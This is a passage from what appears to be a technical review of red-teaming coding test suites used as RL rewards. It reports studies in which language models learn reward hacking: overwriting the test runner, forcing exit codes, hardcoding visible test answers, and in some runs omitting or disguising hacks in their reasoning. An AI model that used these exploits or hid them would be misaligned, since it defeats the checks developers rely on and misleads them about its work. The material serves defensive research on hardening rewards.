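2. If an attack works, a second model, the fixer, reads it and edits the tests or the environment to block it.
3. A third model, the solver, attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the fixer gets the record of the failure and tries again.
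4. The attacker then tries to beat the repaired version.

The loop stops when all three attempts fail or after ten rounds of attacks. During the first eight rounds, the attacker can read the tests. Fixers can share repairs that apply to more than one task. The ablations remove the attacker's access to the tests and the shared repairs, but not the memory of failed attempts, so it is unclear how much that memory helps.

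Gemini 3 Flash was both the attacker and the fixer, and the team then tested the result with stronger models that could not see the tests. On KernelBench, 76% of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the original tests and none beat the final ones. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 61% to 0%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro tried 15 exploit patterns published by other teams, its success rate fell from 62% to 0%.

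These zeros come from only one task, which the team chose because all the KernelBench tasks it used share the same test code. The attackers also had no chance to adapt, because they wrote their programs once and the team scored those same programs against each version of the tests.

More seriously, the final tests also rejected every honest solution. To save time on KernelBench, the team had replaced the solver with the reference solution. The reference never uses the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. The team later showed a model one of the rejected solutions and had it relax two checks. The final tests then accepted 98% of honest solutions by Gemini and 92% of those by Opus, and attack success stayed at zero. But relaxing the same checks in the fifth-round version raised Gemini's unaided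 attack success from 0% to 61%, so an attack rate is hard to interpret without the share of honest solutions that still pass.

An attacker can fail to find exploits even when the tests are still exploitable. In one ablation, repairs were not shared and the attacker could not see the tests. It stopped finding exploits after two rounds, so the loop classified the task as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 still beat the repaired tests in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before the repairs.

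The loop helped less on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which have more varied tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17% when it worked unaided, but only from 50% to 39% when it used exploit patterns that people had discovered. The success rate of honest solvers also fell, from 76% to 65%. For example, a new test for a task about debugging a statistical model blocked fake results but also rejected solutions that added regularization, a common technique. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing their tests. One asked for a file to be overwritten several times before deletion, which looks the same as ordinary deletion inside the test environment.

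### Preparing tests for stronger attackers

Zeng and colleagues address several of these problems. They first move the grader into a separate environment, which receives only the files on a list of expected outputs. The fixer can edit this list as well as the tests. Each repair must then pass three checks. A model judges whether the repair weakens the tests or changes the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a solver without access to the reference or the test code must complete the task from scratch.

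The aim is *weak-to-strong hardening*, in which a weaker model prepares the tests for stronger ones. GPT-5.6-Luna ran up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three stronger models then attacked the results, with three attempts per task. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5, with a model judge confirming the exploits:

| State of the environment | Honest solving | Unaided attack | Attack with known patterns | Attack with sight of the tests |
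|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separating the grader | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation defeats most known exploit patterns because they rely on tampering, but it does little against an attacker who can read the tests. The repair rounds lower that attacker's success rate to 77% after two rounds, 73% after five, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen. The rate was still falling when the rounds ended, and honest solving stays almost unchanged.

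Repeated search matters because each repair changes which exploit is easiest. On one KernelBench task, an attacker returned correct results when the grader checked correctness but zeros when it measured speed. The fixer made the grader check every timed result. Every timed run used the same input, so the attacker then computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then gave each run new inputs, and the next three attacks failed.

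For comparison, the team collected up to 15 successful attacks on each Terminal-Bench task in advance and repaired the tests only once. Under the same validation checks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83% of attempts when it could see the tests. Hiding the tests from the attacker inside the loop was even worse, leaving Opus 5's success rate at 91%. These results support giving the red team more information than the eventual policy will have.

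The hardened tests can still be exploited. When Opus 5 could see the tests, it found at least one exploit on 72% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. On 53 KernelBench tasks with hardened tests, 81% of its attempts worked when it could see the tests, and none worked when it couldn't. The zeros that Zhong and colleagues report for KernelBench also apply only to attackers that couldn't see the tests.

A policy in training is normally blind too, but it makes far more than three attempts and learns from their rewards. One working exploit per task may be enough, since training would make it more common. It is therefore unclear which of these rates best predicts what will happen in a target run. Zeng and colleagues leave testing the method in reinforcement learning to future work. Cost is a minor obstacle, since recorded model fees were about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task.

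### Why repairs need their own checks

A bad repair can be worse than the gap it was meant to close. Suppose a model tries to block `year % 4 == 0` on the leap-year task by adding `assert is_leap(1900) == True`. Since 1900 was not a leap year, the new test rejects the correct program and still accepts the exploit. Training would then reward only wrong programs.

Such mistakes are common. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block exploits on 11 of his tasks, and ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. He examined six of these failing tests and found a bug in each, such as a wrong import, an argument given twice, or an expected result opposite to the documented behavior.

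New tests must reject the exploit as well as pass the reference solution. In a run without the reference check, a model judge marked 7 of the 8 tasks with confirmed exploits as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. In the other repair runs, an outdated file index caused the test writer to target the wrong exploits without triggering an error message.

The sample is small and an older model wrote the tests, so the 61.9% is weak evidence of a general rate. When Rajan later required both conditions and confirmed them by running the code, he obtained tests that met them for all the exploited tasks in his one-shot attacks and for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a released set of training data.

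Even a test that meets both conditions may reject other correct programs. One task in the study by Zeng and colleagues asked a model to write a command-line image classifier. A repaired test accepted all 11 known solutions, but its list of outputs omitted a file that a new honest solution needed. The fixer added the file after a fresh solver failed. When the team removed all three validation checks from the loop, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 91% to 71%. The success rate of attacks with access to the tests also fell, from 63% to 58%, so a developer looking only at attacks would have preferred the worse tests.

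### Training the test writer as well

Some methods turn this contest into training. In UTRL and Code-A1, one model writes programs and is rewarded when they pass, while another writes tests and is rewarded for exposing faults in the programs. EvolveCoder revises the tests in response to candidate programs, and Rajan lists it among the methods that check generated tests against reference solutions. That check matters because a test writer rewarded for making programs fail can exploit its reward by writing wrong tests. These methods are meant to produce better code-writing models or better tests. They are less suited to auditing an existing reward, because the tests keep changing and the results therefore do not show how easily a policy could exploit the original suite.

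## Training a policy to find exploits

A prompted attacker starts every attempt from the same model, so finding an exploit once does not make the next attempt more likely to find it unless someone adds the exploit to the prompt. In reinforcement learning (RL), each rewarded exploit makes similar ones more likely in later attempts, often on other tasks too. An exploit that appears in one sample out of a thousand can become the policy's usual answer within a few hundred training steps.

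*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* shows how quickly a policy can learn an exploit. In its coding environment, a submission can replace the function that runs the tests. The prompt includes the function's name but no hint that the model may redefine it. In early runs, the team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems with 256 samples per step. Before training, the model replaced the function or tried to in 0.09% of samples, which is about one sample every four steps. It began exploiting the loophole regularly after 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it cheated in about 79% of samples on new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. The same training with the loophole closed produced almost no cheating. Each run took about three hours on four high-end GPUs, so a red-team run at this scale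 takes little compute.

### Why a rare exploit gets a large push

Most of these studies train with GRPO. Suppose the policy writes a group of *n* programs for one task and a share *q* of them pass. A program's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It sets how strongly training pushes the policy toward that program, or away from it if the advantage is negative. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is *q* and the sample standard deviation is √(*nq*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1)). A passing program's advantage is therefore

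(1 − *q*) / √(*nq*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1)) = √((*n* − 1)(1 − *q*)/(*nq*)).

In a group of eight, a program that passes alone has an advantage of about 2.5. If six of the eight pass, each passing program has an advantage of about 0.5. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) divides by *n* rather than *n* − 1 when computing the standard deviation, so its formula, √((1 − *q*)/*q*), gives slightly higher values of about 2.6 and 0.6.

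The formula contains no term for correctness. An exploit gets little reinforcement on a task the policy usually solves, because it shares the credit with several correct programs. On a task the policy almost never solves, the exploit may be the only program that passes, and it gets more than four times as much reinforcement.

If all the programs in the group pass, or none do, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the task. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the size of a task's expected update scales with √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the pass rate, so it is largest when half the programs pass.

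Both extremes limit a red-team run. At the lower extreme, training cannot amplify an exploit that the policy never samples, although training on other tasks may eventually lead the policy to sample it. At the upper extreme, the policy has found an exploit that always works, so it passes every time and stops learning, and further training won't lead it to other exploits. The developer then has to block the first exploit and resume the attack, as in the hacker-fixer loop.

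### Training to the optimum on one task

It would be easy to conclude that training favors exploits over correct programs. On a single task, in the ideal case, it does not. Many training runs subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting policy writes program *y*, π(*y*) the probability after training, *R*(*y*) the reward, and β the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

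Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where the sums run over all programs and the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual method for a maximum under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero gives

log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *R*(*y*)/β + a constant,

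so the best policy has π(*y*) proportional to π₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/β).

Every passing program gets a reward of 1, whether it is an exploit or a correct solution, so training multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove this for any two answers with equal rewards and any β in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They study the loss of variety in model outputs, but the proof also applies to exploits. GRPO replaces the reward with the advantage, but within a group the advantage also depends only on whether a program passes, so the same cancellation should hold.

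Consider two tasks on which the starting policy writes an exploit 1% of the time:

- On the easier task, it also writes a correct program 20% of the time. Exploits make up 1/21 of the passing programs, or about 5%, and still do after ideal training. Even if every program eventually passes, only about 5% are exploits.
- On the harder task, it writes a correct program 0.1% of the time. Exploits make up 1/1.1 of the passing programs, or about 91%. If every program eventually passes, nine in ten are exploits.

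The tests are equally easy to exploit in both cases. The outcome differs because of how often the policy can solve the task.

The KL penalty does little to hold down the pass rate. With a reward of 1 for passing and a β of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of passing by *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. If one in a million of the starting model's programs passed, more than 99% of the optimal policy's would. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model. When the reward is a test suite, success means passing the tests, so the result applies to exploits as well as correct solutions.

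### What shifts the ratio in a real run

Real training runs have produced policies that cheat on most tasks, including some they could solve. The single-task result suggests that this cheating starts with hard tasks, and Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They built 256 small Python repositories with eight kinds of weakness, such as editable tests or a file of expected outputs left in the workspace. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking, then trained it with GRPO for 160 steps. Early in the run, hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on tasks the model had initially solved at most 6% of the time than on those it had solved more than 35% of the time.

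The exploits then spread to other tasks. The derivation treats each task separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. If training on hard tasks raises the exploit rate on the easier task above from 1% to 20%, half of the passing programs on that task are now exploits. The reward creates no pressure to undo this, since exploits and correct programs earn the same amount.

Lu and colleagues found exploits in 83% of the trained policy's samples on 120 repository tasks it had not trained on. The policy also exploited some new weaknesses. It read leftover snapshot files in 52% of samples on tasks that contained them, but never used answers hidden in encoded environment variables. The snapshot files more closely resemble the exposed files in training, which may explain the difference.

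The behavior was hard to remove once learned. In another run, the team repaired the tests on the training tasks of a policy that had already learned to hack. Hacking on those tasks fell from 88% to zero within two steps. But after 80 more steps of training, the policy still hacked in 86% of samples on new tasks with unrepaired tests.

A model that learns to cheat on one task can also cheat on another in a different way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which, for example, the model must reach 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test, and can cheat by editing either. After training three models on the puzzle with fine-tuning and RL, the team tested them on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the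 visible tests, a model judge flagged 41% as hacks, up from 4% before any training. The models had cheated on the puzzle mostly by replacing the check, but on HumanEval they wrote the answers to the visible tests into their code. One function that should have found a number's largest proper divisor always returned 1, the expected answer in both visible tests. The rates are approximate, since the judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

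Chance matters too, because each update depends on only a few programs. On the easier task, about 1.6% of groups of eight contain an exploit but no correct program, so the update from those groups reinforces only the exploits. On the harder task, 7.7% of groups contain an exploit but no correct program, and only 0.7% contain a correct program but no exploit. A few groups with only exploits to reinforce can make the exploit more common in later groups.

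Even without bad luck, ordinary training tends to favor whichever passing program starts out more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes policies that settle on a few of many equally good outcomes and attributes this to the training objective. In the simplest case, the policy keeps a separate score for each program and has no KL penalty. On average, each update changes a program's score in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The exploit's score therefore rises ten times as fast as the correct program's on the harder task, while the correct program's score rises 20 times as fast as the exploit's on the easier task.

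A red-team run on easy tasks may train the policy away from an exploit that the same policy would learn from hard ones. The run should therefore include hard tasks, even some that the policy cannot solve.

### What to reward the attacker for

The attacker's reward can be the test result, the same reward the target run will use. Khalifa and colleagues trained this way, with a small additional reward for correct formatting, and used the exact correctness check only to measure the result. But on tasks the policy can solve, this reward mostly trains it to program better. On the easier task above, about 95% of the rewards would go to correct programs.

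A more targeted option is to subtract the result of a hidden correctness check from the test result. An exploit passes the tests but fails the check, so it earns 1. A program that passes both or fails both earns 0. *ATGen* (2025), a method for training test writers, uses a similar criterion to choose its training examples. A code generator searches for programs that pass the current tests but fail a trusted suite, and the test writer then learns to catch them.

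A small deduction from the reward for correct programs can be enough to make the policy favor exploits. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two outcomes become equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. On the easier task, correct programs start out 20 times as common as exploits. With a β of 0.05, deducting 0.15 would make exploits half of all passing programs at the optimum, and deducting 0.3 would make them 20 times as common as correct programs. With a deduction this small, the policy still gets some reward for correct programs, which may help on tasks where it must understand the problem before it can find an exploit.

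Khalifa and colleagues changed the rewards in the opposite direction. They started with a model that had already learned to hack during fine-tuning and subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from its reward for hacks. All three penalties brought the hacking rate below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. Changing the rewards therefore does shift the balance between exploits and correct programs in practice, although the experiment did not test the formula.

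Errors in a hidden check carry over into the reward. If the check wrongly rejects a correct program, that program earns the full reward of an exploit, and the policy learns to write more like it. The run then exposes faults in the check instead of the tests. An exploit that also passes the hidden check earns nothing. On the leap-year task, `year % 4 == 0` would go unrewarded if neither set of tests included a year like 1900. The policy therefore learns to avoid the exploits that the check cannot catch. If the reward were the test result alone, the policy would have no reason to avoid them, but the developer would need another way to recognize them.

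Another problem is that a single run often settles on one exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports 500-step GRPO runs with four open models on a grader vulnerable to the three tricks described earlier. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mainly forced a successful exit code, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly added a configuration file. A developer who ran only one of these models might have repaired one weakness and missed the other.

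GX-Chen and colleagues designed a method that raises the reward for less likely outputs that meet a quality threshold, so that the optimal policy produces all outputs meeting the threshold equally often. They used it to get more varied outputs from language models and from models that design molecules. A red team could apply it to confirmed exploits so that the policy keeps producing the rare ones as well as the common ones, but it would only help with exploits the policy had already sampled.

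A developer could also reward the policy for reporting a weakness instead of exploiting it. The report would include two short, wrong programs that differ by a few lines, only one of which passes the tests. The difference would show which lines defeat the tests and make the report easy to verify. This idea is untested, and the policy might learn to submit false reports if verification is weak.

### Whether to tell the policy to hack

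In the overwrite-tests runs, the model had to discover the loophole and start using it without being asked. Telling the model to hack removes one or both of these obstacles. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a case where this made a large difference. The group built a testbed called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own exploitable grader, which is compared with a secure grader. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. In one of the harder ones, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gives the submission, so the submission can change those inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions also contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

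The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single attempts and second attempts with feedback, and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable grader's rewards and the secure grader's grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that gap were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the exploitable grader missed.

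EleutherAI decided against the explicit prompt because it was too unlike ordinary training. That is a good reason when studying how hacking emerges, but a weaker one for a red team trying to find as many exploits as possible.

The *Transmissible Strategy* study separates knowledge of an exploit from permission to use it. Its system prompts described all three tricks, but the wording around them ranged from a request to use them to a ban. With every model, training raised the pass rate on the exploitable grader while the pass rate on a stricter one stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In a second set of runs, the prompt did not mention hacking, but the models had been trained on synthetic documents about how the tests and their environment work. All four still learned to hack. Knowledge of an exploit may therefore matter more than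 permission to use it, and models trained on a lot of software documentation may already have learned about many exploits.

Hacking learned under an instruction may depend on that instruction. Khalifa and colleagues told two models during training that they could make the test always return true. The models did so almost every time, but almost stopped when the team removed the instruction afterward. An instructed run can show that an exploit works and that RL can make it common, but not how readily a model would learn it in the target run without the instruction. A developer who wants to know both needs a second run without the instruction.

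### The KL penalty and the starting model

A KL penalty should be less important when training an attacker than when training a model meant for users, since nobody will deploy the attacker. Lu and colleagues compared runs with and without one. They define *onset* as the first step at which hacks average at least 20% of samples over the previous ten steps and stay at or above 10% for the next 20. Onset came at step 72 without the penalty and at step 83 with a penalty weight of 0.05. In the last ten steps, hacks made up 66% of samples without the penalty and 67% with it. The penalty slightly delayed hacking in this setting but did not prevent it. A red team looking for exploits can probably leave it out, but one that wants to predict the target run should use that run's settings.

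The starting model matters more. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. With a few exceptions, the fine-tuned models became more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the models' tendency to hack more than their ability to do so.

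A much smaller number of cheating examples can have a large effect once RL begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models on the puzzle with RL alone, and only two learned to hack. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but 1.2% of these passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Once RL began, several learned to hack within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked in 96% of its answers. When the team removed the cheating examples and repeated the same RL, hacking stayed near zero.

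To rule out dataset size as an explanation, the team also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed hacks. Models started hacking earlier when the share was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every share, while Qwen2.5-3B reached only 19% with the smallest share and about 50% with the larger ones.

Developers could therefore train one model on many known exploits and use it as an attacker against new test suites. It would probably find hacks faster than an ordinary model, but its training examples might narrow its search. Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions and then trained with RL, and nearly all of its hacks replaced the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, trained only with RL, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, but the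 two models also differ in size, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A red team could use both a model trained on exploits, for speed, and the target run's starting model, for realism.

### Exploits that appear only during training

RL can find exploits that a search before training misses. Lu and colleagues had a larger model repair the tests before training, based on what the starting policy could exploit. It repaired only 9 of the 256 repositories, and the policy then learned to hack as much as it had without repairs, with hacks making up 37% of all training samples. When the repairs instead took place during training, in response to the exploits the policy found, 82 patches covered 81 repositories, and hacks fell to 0.3% of samples.

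Lu and colleagues conclude that repairs made before training miss weaknesses that appear only as the policy improves, but another of their runs makes this less clear. They again repaired the tests before training, but copied each successful repair to similar repositories. Six repairs became 192, and hacks fell to 0.05% of samples. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from not reusing repairs rather than from making them too early. Still, neither search before training fixed any of the 64 repositories in two of the eight families, while the repairs made during training did. The study's 20 runs cover almost as many conditions, so most results probably rest on a single run.

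RL also found faults in ordinary test suites with few tests. For 32 other repositories, the team moved the grader into a separate process, locked the test files and removed stray data. The only remaining weakness was that each task had just two or three tests. During 60 steps of training, 22% of samples were wrong programs that passed these tests. One task gives a number *a* and asks for the largest possible greatest common divisor of *a* XOR *b* and *a* AND *b* (both bitwise), where *b* is positive and smaller than *a*. The only examples were 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number one less than a power of two, but the answer for 15 is 5.

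To catch these programs without a reference solution, the team ran passing programs for the same task on five new inputs. If two programs gave different answers, at least one had to be wrong. A model then turned the disagreements into new tests, and the reference solution supplied the expected answers. These tests lowered the share of passing programs that were wrong to 2%. A red team could use the same comparison to sort the programs it finds, but it would miss a bug that all the passing programs share. When all the programs agreed, the team also checked their answers against the task description, which might catch some of these shared bugs.

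### Why a failed attack does not show that the tests are sound

djinn is the clearest counterexample. Every problem has an exploitable grader by design, yet the Qwen 3 models rarely learned to exploit them without an instruction. A developer who did not know about the planted exploits could have taken those runs as evidence that the graders were sound.

The outcome depends heavily on the model and its preparation, even when the tests are known to be weak:

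| Study | Policy | Preparation before RL | Result of RL without an instruction to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | None | Little or no hacking |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Eight open models | None | Two learned to hack |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning data with 1.2% hacks | Hacks in 96% of answers |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* | Qwen3-4B | None | Hacks in 79% of samples on new problems |
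| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* | Four open models | Documents about the test environment | All four learned to hack |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning data with 27% hacks | Hacks in 83% of samples on new tasks |

The rates are not directly comparable because the tasks and exploits differ, but the Countdown-Code runs all used the same puzzle and exploitable test. A red team that chose one of the eight models at random and trained it with RL alone would have had a three-in-four chance of finding no sustained hacking. If the target run then started from a model with a few hacks in its fine-tuning data, it could still learn to cheat almost every time. A red-team model should therefore have the same training history as the target model, or one that makes it more likely to hack.

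A run can also stop too early. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the policy showed almost no hacking for the first 50 steps and passed the onset threshold at step 72, so a 50-step red-team run would have missed nearly all of the hacking. The overwrite-tests runs took even longer. A longer run may still not help if the policy never samples the exploit, or if it learns to solve the tasks honestly first.

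Sometimes the attack succeeds but the inspection misses it. In the *Transmissible Strategy* runs where the models had learned about the exploits from documents, the reasoning that came with the code omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of confirmed cases for the Qwen models and nearly all of them for Gemma and Llama. The stricter grader used the same test inputs as the exploitable one, so it also passed programs that had memorized the answers. Most of the Qwen models' apparently genuine passes came from such programs.

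A partial remedy is to test the attacker before trusting a negative result. The red team can plant a known exploit in a copy of the test suite and run the same attack on it, with the same model, reward and number of steps. If the attacker misses the planted exploit, its failure on the original tests is weak evidence that they are secure, whereas finding it makes the negative result more credible for similar weaknesses. An attacker that can replace `run_tests()` might still miss a bug that shows up only in the year 1900, so the red team needs to plant several kinds of exploit.

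## Measuring robustness by the budget an exploit costs

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a test suite is robust when the attacker searched for longer. One way to score a test suite is therefore by the search budget an attacker uses before finding a confirmed exploit, assuming that better tests take more search to beat. A red team could also use this score to decide when to stop.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, comes closest to measuring the budget needed to find an exploit. Ray wrote deliberately flawed checkers for math answers and JSON tool calls, then searched for exploits by trying answers from a fixed pool of templates. In 100 trials per checker, the search found an exploit within two attempts 94 times for math and 98 times for JSON, and within four attempts every time. It found no exploits in stricter checkers at any budget tested.

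The JSON result adds little information beyond the checker's false-positive rate. In a separate experiment, the flawed JSON checker accepted 87% of wrong calls, and at that rate at least one of two independent draws would succeed 98% of the time. The zeros apply only to the templates in the pool, and a language model can write programs that no template covers.

### Units for the budget

A red team can count its budget in several ways, and each supports different comparisons:

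| Measure | Unit | Comparable when |
|---|---|---|
| Search before the first confirmed exploit | Samples | Attempts are of similar size |
| Exploit rate | Confirmed exploits per 1,000 samples | Attempts and the mix of tasks are similar |
| Training before onset | Steps | Batch size, training settings and onset threshold match |
| Distance from the starting policy | KL divergence, in nats | Runs start from the same policy |
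| Cost | Dollars or GPU-hours | Prices and hardware match |

Samples are the easiest unit to compare across tasks if the attacker stays the same. They can mislead when attackers differ, because one sample may be a short program or an hour of work by an agent. Dollar cost can measure both, but it changes with prices and models. In Rajan's first attack on 49 tasks, 18 of Claude Sonnet 4's 127 patches were exploits, or 142 per 1,000 samples, and the model fees were about 13 cents per exploited task. The first two runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, against the same tests, cost $3.32 together. The run with the reference excerpt exploited 28 tasks and the run without it exploited 14, for an average of about 8 cents per exploited task.

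The number of training steps before an exploit emerges depends heavily on the policy. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems, using other language models rather than test suites as graders. They date onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which an exploit's share of the outputs is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. In one run, the grader accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. Exploitation still began only at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, presumably because the policy rarely left out the box. A late onset can therefore occur because the policy seldom tries the exploit, even when the grader is very weak.

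A further complication is that GPU time depends on whether an exploit takes over during the run. The main runs by Lyu and colleagues all lasted 300 steps, but they took 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise, because the exploits were much shorter than real answers.

### Estimating the exploit rate

Suppose each sample is an exploit with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* samples contain no exploit is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one, the red team needs

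*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

For an exploit with a rate of 0.001, that is about 3,000 samples. Searches would need 1,000 samples on average, but half would succeed within about 693.

Because of this spread, one measured budget is a poor estimate. If the first exploit appears at sample 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.37%, a factor of nearly 150. If the red team keeps sampling until it has found 100 exploits, the standard error falls to about 10% of the rate. The number of exploits per 1,000 samples, measured over a fixed budget, is therefore a more reliable score than the number of samples before the first exploit.

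If a search finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*.

The table applies this bound to a target run of 76,800 samples, the size of the runs by Lyu and colleagues (300 steps of 256 samples):

| Samples without an exploit | Upper bound on the rate | Exploits in 76,800 samples at that rate |
|---|---|---|
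| 3 | 63% | 48,500 |
| 49 | 5.9% | 4,550 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 230 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 77 |
| 76,800 | 0.004% | 3 |
| 230,000 | 0.0013% | 1 |

The top two rows match real searches. Zhong and colleagues stop their hacker-fixer loop after three failed attacks. On KernelBench, none of the 49 attackers that couldn't see the tests found the exploit of slowing down the reference. If those 49 attempts are treated as independent, their failure rules out only rates above about 6%. The three attempts in the loop are not independent, because later attackers see the earlier failures, so the 63% bound is only a rough guide.

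The last column assumes that the rate stays at its starting value, but training raises the rate of exploits that earn rewards. A few exploits may still do no harm. In a run by Lyu and colleagues that started from a policy with no planted exploits, only 5 of 76,800 responses were exploits of the kinds they tracked, and exploitation never became common. At that rate, a search of 3,000 samples would have had about an 18% chance of finding one. In their main runs, which used planted exploits, each exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset. If test suites behave similarly, which nobody has shown, about 1,000 clean samples would be the minimum worth having.

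Only samples that the tests evaluate should count toward *n*. Ray ran 80 faulty JSON strings through an open-source validator, which accepted none, but only because it could not parse any of them. In an attack on R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks built from code repositories, Rajan guards against a similar mistake by counting a task only if the reference passes its tests and at least one attacker patch can be applied. Sixteen of the 20 sampled tasks qualified.

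### Searches that end without an exploit

Failed attacks also make it harder to average the number of samples an exploit takes. Suppose a red team attacks ten tasks with at most 1,000 samples each. Four attacks succeed, after 150, 300, 500 and 850 samples, and the other six reach the limit. The four successes average 450 samples, but this leaves out the hardest tasks. Counting each failure as 1,000 samples raises the average to 780, which is still too low because those attacks would have needed more than 1,000.

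Statisticians call such observations *censored*. The red team knows only that the first exploit on those six tasks lies beyond 1,000 samples, if there is one. If all ten tasks had the same exploit rate, the best estimate of the average number of samples per exploit would be the total number of samples divided by the number of exploits found. That is 7,800/4, or 1,950, more than four times the average for the four tasks where the red team found an exploit.

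Tasks rarely have the same rate, so a curve is usually a better summary. In this example, 90% of the tasks remain unexploited after 150 samples, 80% after 300, 70% after 500 and 60% after 850. More than half are still unexploited at 1,000 samples, where the curve ends, so the red team can report the median budget only as more than 1,000 samples. If the sample limits differ between tasks, the Kaplan–Meier method gives a similar curve by counting only the tasks still under attack each time an exploit is found.

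The same problem arises with training runs. Of Lyu and colleagues' 21 runs on hard problems with planted exploits, 12 reached onset within 300 steps, and the other 9 are censored at step 300. The team used a Cox model, a standard regression for censored times, to relate onset to the starting conditions, and modeled each exploit's onset separately. The first exploit to take over usually keeps the others from spreading.

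Once a policy learns one exploit, it may stop searching for others, so a 300-step run does not show that the others take more than 300 steps to find. A policy may also learn to solve the task as intended before it finds the exploit. Counting either case as an ordinary failure to find the exploit in a Kaplan–Meier curve assumes that the exploit would still have appeared at the usual rate. Red teams should therefore record why each run ended.

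### Distance from the starting policy

KL divergence measures how far optimization has moved the policy, whatever the method. The simplest method is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws *n* programs and keeps the one with the highest reward. If no two programs tie, its KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on *n*. Let *u* be the share of the policy's samples that score below a given program. Under ordinary sampling, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* samples it has density *n* · *u*^(*n* − 1), and log *u* averages −1/*n*. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

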